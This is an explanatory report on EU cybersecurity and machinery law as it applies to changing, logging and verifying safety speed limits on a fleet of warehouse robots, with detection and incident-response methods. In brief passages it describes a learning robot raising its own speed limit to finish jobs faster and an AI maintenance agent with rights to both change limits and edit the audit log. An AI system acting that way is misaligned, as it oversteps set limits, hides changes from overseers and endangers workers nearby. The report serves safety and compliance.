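The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of products with digital elements, requires makers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible, according to Sorena AI's *CRA Security Updates vs Functionality Updates FAQ* (2026), a commercial guide. A maker whose firmware comes as a single file may claim that separation isn't feasible, so the operator still needs the contract clause on separate releases.

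The law treats a release according to what it changes, whatever its label. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* explains that security updates generally do not count as substantial modifications if they only reduce cybersecurity risk and leave the product's intended purpose unchanged. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), a feature update that changes the product's original functions, type or performance can count as one, whether it ships alone or with a security fix. The reason given is that new features usually give attackers more to attack. A higher speed limit changes performance but gives attackers no new way in, so it may well fall outside this definition.

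When a change counts as a substantial modification, makers can reuse tests for the unchanged parts, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance. The assessment should concentrate on the modified parts but still consider their effect on the whole product. That is also a sensible rule for safety tests, although a small change in timing can affect every stop. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the final guidance of 27 July 2026 covers substantial modification but is not binding, since only the Court of Justice can rule definitively.

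### Substantial modification of a machine

The EU's new law on machines uses the same term for something else. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
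- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s increases a risk. But if the maker designed the setting to be adjustable over that range, it foresaw the change, and the existing scanner may be enough. The firm's release would then probably not be a substantial modification. It probably would be one if the firm installed outside software to exceed the maker's maximum and the robots needed additional scanners connected to the safety controller. The rule should still apply if the firm left those scanners out, because the condition is whether the change requires them.

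Anyone who substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer. They must carry out the conformity assessment and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine meets the requirements. They can do the assessment themselves if the machine is outside the regulation's list of higher-risk categories, but an outside body must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning whose behaviour continues to evolve. People who modify a machine for their own non-professional use are exempt.

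This leaves a wide gap for limits, because a harmful value can lie well inside the range the maker planned. The regulation allows member states to set their own rules for protecting workers who use machines. The operator's duties for ordinary changes of limits come mainly from those rules and the maker's instructions.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Law | Already applies | Still to come |
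|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties, since 11 September 2026 | Most other duties, including separate security updates, from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Some administrative provisions; the older Machinery Directive still governs new machines | Safety requirements and the rule on substantial modification, from 20 January 2027 |

The CRA's duty to report actively exploited weaknesses within 24 hours also covers products already on the market, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains. The Act's other duties generally apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). The logistics firm therefore has no legal claim to separate security updates for its present robots. The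 European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline lists some of the supporting standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

Manufacturers tried to delay the cybersecurity parts of the Machinery Regulation until the same day in December 2027. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that they cited duplicated work, late standards and costs of more than one million euros per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive and that firms that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time.

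Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, record that the Commission foresaw no delay, despite the request. They give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, the final version of the draft standard on protecting machines against corruption. In July the European Union amended the regulation so that additional requirements for high-risk AI in machines will apply by 2 August 2028, but it did not change the January date.

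### UN Regulation 156 as a model

Road vehicles already have a regulation specifically for software updates, UN Regulation 156. The EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has a working system for managing updates, and then receives a certificate valid for at most three years. If an update affects something the authority approved, such as braking, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing it.

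Most of its rules translate easily to a robot fleet:

| Rule for vehicles | Equivalent for robot limits |
|---|---|
| Identify the vehicles an update is meant for and check that it suits their configuration | A list of serial numbers, with each robot's site, tool and load |
| Record whether the update affects an approved system | A signed review of every safety function it affects |
| Give approved software an identification number that an inspector can read from the vehicle | A number for the safety firmware and configuration, readable at the robot |
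| Return to the previous version or a safe state if the update fails | The old limits, or a parked robot |
| Tell the user the purpose of the update and what it changes | Release notes that list every changed limit |
| If a remote update needs a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, proceed only with a skilled person present or in control | A technician who validates the limits on site |

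The last rule is the most useful one for limits because it allows remote delivery but requires more than a download to complete the change. A version for robots should be made stricter by dropping "or in control", because an engineer watching from another city cannot measure how a robot stops on a dusty floor.

The model has two weaknesses for robots. An authority can approve one type of car for everyone because a car's brakes must work on any public road, but the right speed limit for a robot depends on the aisle. Approval of the robot type could cover the update system and the ceiling but not the limit set in a particular warehouse. The vehicle rules also depend on an outside authority that examines the manufacturer's procedures, whereas makers of most industrial robots in the EU declare conformity themselves. An operator can partly make up for this by asking to audit the maker's release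 process before buying, though a customer with 2,000 robots is more likely to be allowed to than one with five.

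## Logging changes and finding robots whose limits have moved

Once a new limit is in force in all ten warehouses, the logistics firm has to know whether it stays the same on all 2,000 robots. A log of every change helps, but the firm also needs checks that work without the log, because an intruder may have changed a limit without leaving an entry.

### One entry in the log

Suppose a technician confirms the new speed limit of 0.6 m/s on robot 0417. The log entry might look like this:

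| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 212 on this robot |
| Time | 9 February 2027, 10:42 UTC, after the safety controller's 1,386th start |
| Who | Technician 31, logged in at the robot, confirmation button held |
| How the change arrived | Signed file through the fleet channel |
| Setting | Speed limit near people |
| Old and new value | 0.5 m/s, 0.6 m/s |
| Safety configuration | Version 8 replaced by version 9, with the hash of each |
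| Safety firmware | 4.2.1, unchanged |
| Approval | Change request 88, signed by the safety engineer and the integrator |
| Validation | Entry 213, 11:05: stopped in 0.38 m with the heaviest load, protective field tested from each side, passed |
| Link | Hash of entry 211 |

With the old value in the log, a reviewer can see that the change widened the limit and knows which value to restore. The firmware version matters because the same number can have a different effect in another version.

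Validation gets its own entry because the technician can test a limit only after the controller has applied it. The log software therefore adds the reference to entry 213 when it displays the table. A change entry with no matching validation suggests that a robot has an untested limit, and a simple program can search for these entries every night.

If a script or an AI agent makes the change, the entry should name both the program's own account and the person who started the job. The log should also include rejected attempts. One wrong password is probably a technician's mistake, but if 40 robots reject the same file in one night, the firm has either an intruder or a broken script, and can investigate before any limit has changed.

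Payload changes don't belong in this log. If each robot does 200 jobs a day and changes its payload setting twice per job, the fleet makes 800,000 changes a day. At 100 bytes each, these entries would take up about 146 gigabytes in five years and make the few entries about speed limits hard to find. The robots can keep payload changes in an ordinary log for a few weeks and add an entry to the safety log only when a value falls outside the expected range.

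### Protecting the log from whoever made the change

An engineer who can raise a limit and also edit the log can hide the change. So can a program with an engineer's rights. The following design makes this much harder:

1. The safety controller writes the entry itself before it applies the new limit, and rejects the change if it can't write the entry.
2. Each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone edits entry 150, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 151.
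3. The controller signs each entry with a private key that never leaves it. Without this, someone could edit entry 150 and recalculate every later hash.
4. The robot sends a copy to a log server that accepts new entries and offers no way to change old ones.
5. The people who run the log server have no right to change limits, and the people who change limits have no administrator's rights on the log server.

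Deleting the latest entries is harder to detect than editing an old one, because the remaining entries still link correctly. The controller therefore needs an entry counter that a reset can't turn back, like the version counter that protects against old signed settings. The task controller, which passes the entries on, could also withhold them. If every robot sends its latest entry number once an hour, the server can flag a gap in the numbers or a robot that has stopped reporting.

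Signed entries are only as reliable as the program that writes them. An intruder who can replace the safety controller's program, as the default password on MiR's robots allowed, can install one that writes no entries. Entries already copied to the server would still be reliable, and the time of the last one is the earliest the replacement could have happened.

Firms are most likely to break the fifth rule, because the same two or three people often run all the servers. A firm that uses an AI agent for server maintenance may also give it access to both the release system and the log server. A small firm can pay its integrator to hold the second copy.

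The log also records technicians' work. If managers use it to compare how quickly technicians confirm changes, the technicians may start to share accounts, and the log will no longer show who did what. For this reason, the example entry uses a staff number instead of a name. The list that matches numbers to names can stay with someone who opens it only after an incident.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

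Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which lists the safety requirements for machine design, makes some of this a legal duty for machines sold in the EU from 20 January 2027.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to keep that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. A speed limit is part of the configuration, so a robot that lets someone raise it without recording the change would not comply. The duty also covers hardware that gives access to critical software, such as a network port.

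Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must be available for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning as it works seems to fit, but it is unclear whether the term covers one whose AI model changes only when the firm releases a new version.

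Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A maker could therefore keep the log in a form that only its own staff can open, and an operator who suspected a problem with a robot would have to ask the maker for help. A purchase contract can avoid this by giving the operator direct access.

Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to establish the limits of the safety functions. The design must prevent any modification to settings or rules, by the machine or an operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. For example, a robot must not learn to raise its speed limit to finish jobs sooner. Integrators can apparently still adjust settings within the range the manufacturer planned, provided that the adjustments are safe for the site.

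The *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, which makes safety controls, explains that there is no period in which makers can choose between the old and new rules. A product that a customer or dealer already has in stock on 20 January 2027 needs no new declaration, but on Pilz's reading one still in the maker's own warehouse comes under the new rules. The logistics firm's existing robots need not keep a tracing log. If it orders 200 more for delivery in spring 2027, only the new robots will have to keep one, and the firm should plan its monitoring around the older ones.

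### What counts as an intervention in prEN 50742

The regulation does not specify what a log entry must contain, but CENELEC's draft standard prEN 50742 fills this gap in part. It defines a tracing log as data recording interventions that affect the safety-related control system. Changes to safety variables, calibration data and safety firmware count as interventions, but normal operational changes, such as opening a safety gate, do not. Corruption is narrower and means an accidental or illegitimate modification of data that could lead to a hazardous situation. If two people deliberately approve a wrong limit, the change is probably not corruption, but it is an intervention, so the robot still has to log it.

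In one of the draft's examples, replacing a PLC module with an identical spare does not count as an intervention. Applying this to a laser scanner could cause trouble, because an identical spare scanner may load its protective fields from a parameter server, where someone may have altered them. A change to the fields should count as an intervention even though the replacement does not, and a buyer should check that the robot logs the change.

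The maker can comply in two ways. Approach A is for makers who do not use IEC 62443. After the ordinary risk assessment, the designer assesses the threats, removes the weaknesses that could lead to a hazard, reduces those that remain, and tells the user in the instructions what protection the site must add. The draft excludes the likelihood of being a target from the assessment, so the designer may not argue that nobody would attack the machine. Approach B applies IEC 62443 to the maker's development process, the whole machine and its components, and lists the requirements each must meet.

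### How little a compliant log may contain

Under approach A, the machine must record interventions automatically from the day it goes into service. The log needs to show only the type of intervention, the order of the entries (using a time or a count of restarts, for example), and any deletion of the log. An entry such as "Safety configuration changed, checksum A3F2, start 1,386" would probably be enough. It need not show who made or approved the change, and it can omit the old and new values if a checksum identifies the configuration. At the draft's highest level, each person and program must log in with a unique identity, so the identity would be available to the robot, but the logging clauses do not require it in the record.

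Approach A also lets the machine ignore interventions that leave the protected data unchanged, so rejected attempts can go unrecorded. Approach B includes the IEC 62443-3-3 requirement on auditable events, which covers failed requests as well as configuration changes. Each record shows the source of the event, such as a user account, and its result. Approach B looks like the better choice for an operator who wants to know who raised a limit, and the maker's documents should state which approach it used.

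The rest of the logging clauses are stronger:

- The machine keeps each record for at least five years, and this also applies under approach B.
- The maker protects the log against tampering, and only an authorised procedure can delete it.
- The log may be on the machine or on separate storage, such as a server.
- The maker explains how to open and interpret the log. If the format is binary, the maker should document it well enough for anyone to write a converter.
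- If digital evidence is not reasonably practicable, physical evidence such as a broken seal takes its place.

The phrase "protected against tampering" is vague. A log behind the same password as the speed limit might qualify, even though the person who changed the limit could also delete the log entry. Deleting an entry has to leave its own record, which at least shows that something is missing.

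By early October, CENELEC had dealt with the comments from the enquiry that closed in February 2026 and sent a final draft to the national standards bodies for their last vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. The final draft's clauses may differ from those of the enquiry draft.

Even after a standard is published, makers can presume that a machine built to it meets the regulation only if the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by the construction equipment makers' association CECE on an April meeting, says the Commission plans to carry over most existing machinery standards, with restrictions where they have gaps, and is examining cybersecurity as one such area. Makers that follow an older standard may therefore be unable to presume that a robot's logs comply.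 *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025) reported that the Commission also planned a guide to the regulation by January 2027, with one of five working groups on corruption. Makers may have the guide only days before the rules apply.

### Comparing checksums across the fleet

Operators can already monitor their own robots. In the simplest form of fleet comparison, each robot sends a checksum of its safety configuration to a server every hour, and the server flags any robot whose checksum differs from the rest. This inexpensive check finds a technician's typing mistake on one robot within an hour.

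Robots with identical limits can have different checksums, because each robot's configuration may include calibration data for its own arm. The server would then flag all 2,000 robots every hour. The maker can avoid this by calculating two checksums, one for the settings that all robots share and one for the individual values. Otherwise the server needs an expected checksum for each serial number.

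If the firm changes its limits twice a year, the server will also flag 4,000 approved differences. A program can match these with the change requests, so that people look only at the rest. People also need to check robots that stop reporting, since the server can't compare their limits with those of the others.

The comparison misses two kinds of change. In the first, an intruder has taken over the computer that sends the report, and it keeps sending last month's checksum. The server therefore lists the robot as normal, even though its limit is now 1.0 m/s.

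In the second, a faulty or malicious update reaches every robot. All 2,000 checksums change to the same new value, so the server flags nothing. An update that reaches slightly more than half the fleet is worse. If 1,100 robots have the wrong limit and the server treats the most common checksum as the right one, it will flag the 900 correct robots, and a technician may then give them the wrong limit too.

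The remedy for the second problem is a reference value that does not come from the robots. The integrator can supply the approved checksum or hash with the validation report, and the firm can store it on a computer that the fleet channel cannot write to. The release program must not update the reference automatically, because a harmful release would then change the reference to match itself. With two changes a year, a person can enter the new value by hand.

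### Remote attestation

An independent reference is no help against a robot that sends a false report. For this, the operator needs remote attestation, in which protected hardware on the robot signs a report of the software and settings that the robot started with. In outline:

1. When the safety controller starts, its first program, which nobody can rewrite, calculates the hash of the next program and stores it in a security chip before that program runs.
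2. Each program does the same for the one after it. The chip combines every new hash with the value it already holds, and no program can set that value back without a restart.
3. The safety firmware adds the hash of the safety configuration.
4. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the combined value, much as a safety controller can do for a technician's own device.
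5. The server checks the signature with the public key on file for that serial number, and compares the combined value with the approved one.

The order of the steps makes the report hard to fake. Altered firmware could supply the old hash of the configuration, but the program before it has already stored the altered firmware's own hash in the chip. A robot can also use secure boot, which follows a similar sequence but refuses to run unapproved software, whereas attestation lets the software run and shows the server that it ran.

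Attestation covers only the computer whose startup the chip has recorded. A chip on the task controller's board proves nothing about a safety controller on another board, so a buyer told that a robot "supports attestation" should ask which computer it covers. Like secure boot, attestation misses changes in memory since the last start, so the firm should restart each robot regularly and request a report immediately afterwards.

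The firm also has to keep the list of approved values up to date. If the AI model and the limits share one computer, the list changes with every weekly release, and an engineer who has to approve 52 new values a year will probably stop checking them closely. If the limits are on a small, separate safety controller, the list changes perhaps three or four times a year.

A valid report also does not show that the robot is safe, because a longer gripper, a scanner knocked out of position or worn brakes would leave every hash unchanged. Robots without a suitable chip cannot gain one through an update, so for many existing fleets the practical alternative is to measure the robots.

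### How many robots to measure

A technician can check a limit without relying on the robot's own reports. For the 0.5 m/s limit, the technician marks a 10 m lane, puts a large box beside it so that the scanner registers something nearby, and commands the robot to drive at 0.55 m/s. The robot passes only if the safety controller stops it. If it covers the 10 m in about 18 seconds, someone has raised the limit. If it takes 20 seconds, the test is inconclusive, because the task controller may have held the speed to 0.5 m/s.

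If someone has altered 20 of the firm's 2,000 robots and the firm measures 280 chosen at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered robot. Each altered robot has an 86% chance of being left out (1,720 of 2,000), so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.86²⁰, or 5%. At ten minutes per robot, the measurements take about 47 hours of work, or three working days for two technicians.

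| Altered robots among 2,000 | Robots to measure for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 |
| 5 | about 900 |
| 20 | about 280 |
| 200 | about 29 |
| 2,000 | 1 |

Sampling therefore works well against a bad update that has reached every robot, because measuring one robot is enough to find it. Fleet comparison misses this kind of change. Sampling is nearly useless against an insider who alters a single robot, and the log and fleet comparison are better for finding that.

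The firm can spread the work by measuring ten robots a day, which covers 280 robots in 28 days. An altered limit might then be in force for a month before anyone finds it, so routine sampling is a backup for the faster checks. After a fleet update, the firm should measure a few robots the same day.

The figures apply only if the robots are chosen at random. Technicians tend to take the robots nearest the workshop, and if the fleet software picks the sample, someone who has taken over that software can leave out the altered robots. A person can instead draw serial numbers at random on the morning of the test, using a spreadsheet on an office computer.

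During the same visit, the technician can look for signs that someone has opened the robot. CENELEC's draft counts broken seals, scratches and damaged port covers as evidence, and requires a way to detect physical tampering at every level above zero. Numbered seals are better than plain ones because an intruder can buy plain seals to replace the ones they broke. The technician checks each number against a list and treats a wrong number as seriously as a broken seal.

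### From a flag to a robot back at work

When the firm finds a limit that nobody approved, it has to protect the people nearby first and then find out what happened, in an order that doesn't destroy the evidence:

1. **Stop the robot.** Someone at the site presses the emergency stop, because a robot with altered software may ignore a remote command. The firm closes the fleet channel for all robots until it knows whether the change came that way. It leaves the robot's computers switched on if it can do so safely, since a restart may erase what is in memory.
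2. **Preserve the record.** A technician copies the log, the safety configuration and the firmware version to storage that the fleet software cannot reach, notes the time and the displayed checksum, and photographs the seals. This has to come before any repair, because restoring the settings overwrites the altered ones. If someone has been injured, the accident investigators may need the robot exactly as it is.
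3. **Restore the approved limits.** The reference copy is the right source. A backup from last week may already contain the altered value. If the intruder could have replaced the firmware, the technician reinstalls that first, from the maker's original. The firm also closes the route that the change took and replaces any password or key that the intruder may have, or the limit may move again the next night.
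4. **Validate.** A qualified person measures speed and stopping distance at the robot, as after any other change. For robots built to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the instructions should help, because Hartmann and colleagues found that the new edition expands the information for users to cover validation of safety function parameters.
5. **Return the robot to service.** A person responsible for safety releases it, and the log gets an entry for the restoration and one for the test. The Machinery Regulation requires a deliberate action to restart a machine after a stoppage, except where an automatic restart causes no hazard. After an unexplained change of limits, a person at the robot should always do it.

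Finding one altered robot gives little indication of how many others there are. In the example with 20 altered robots, a sample of 280 would find about three on average and leave about 17 in service. Once the firm finds one, it has to check every robot that the same route could have reached. Checking the whole fleet would take about 333 hours, or just over four days for ten technicians. In the meantime, the firm can keep unchecked robots running in areas that people don't enter.

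Most flags will have an ordinary cause, such as a technician who replaced a scanner and forgot to file the request. The robot should still stay out of service until someone has found the cause, because a change made by a forgetful technician looks the same on the server as one made by an intruder. Staff will resent this if it happens every day, so the firm should make requests quick enough to file at the robot.

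If the cause is a weakness in the product, the maker has duties too. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, after the 24-hour warning the maker must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning that someone is exploiting the weakness, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because these duties fall on the maker, the operator has to start the process by telling the maker. It should do so in writing and attach the preserved log, because the maker may be the only one who can tell whether other customers' robots have the same altered limit.
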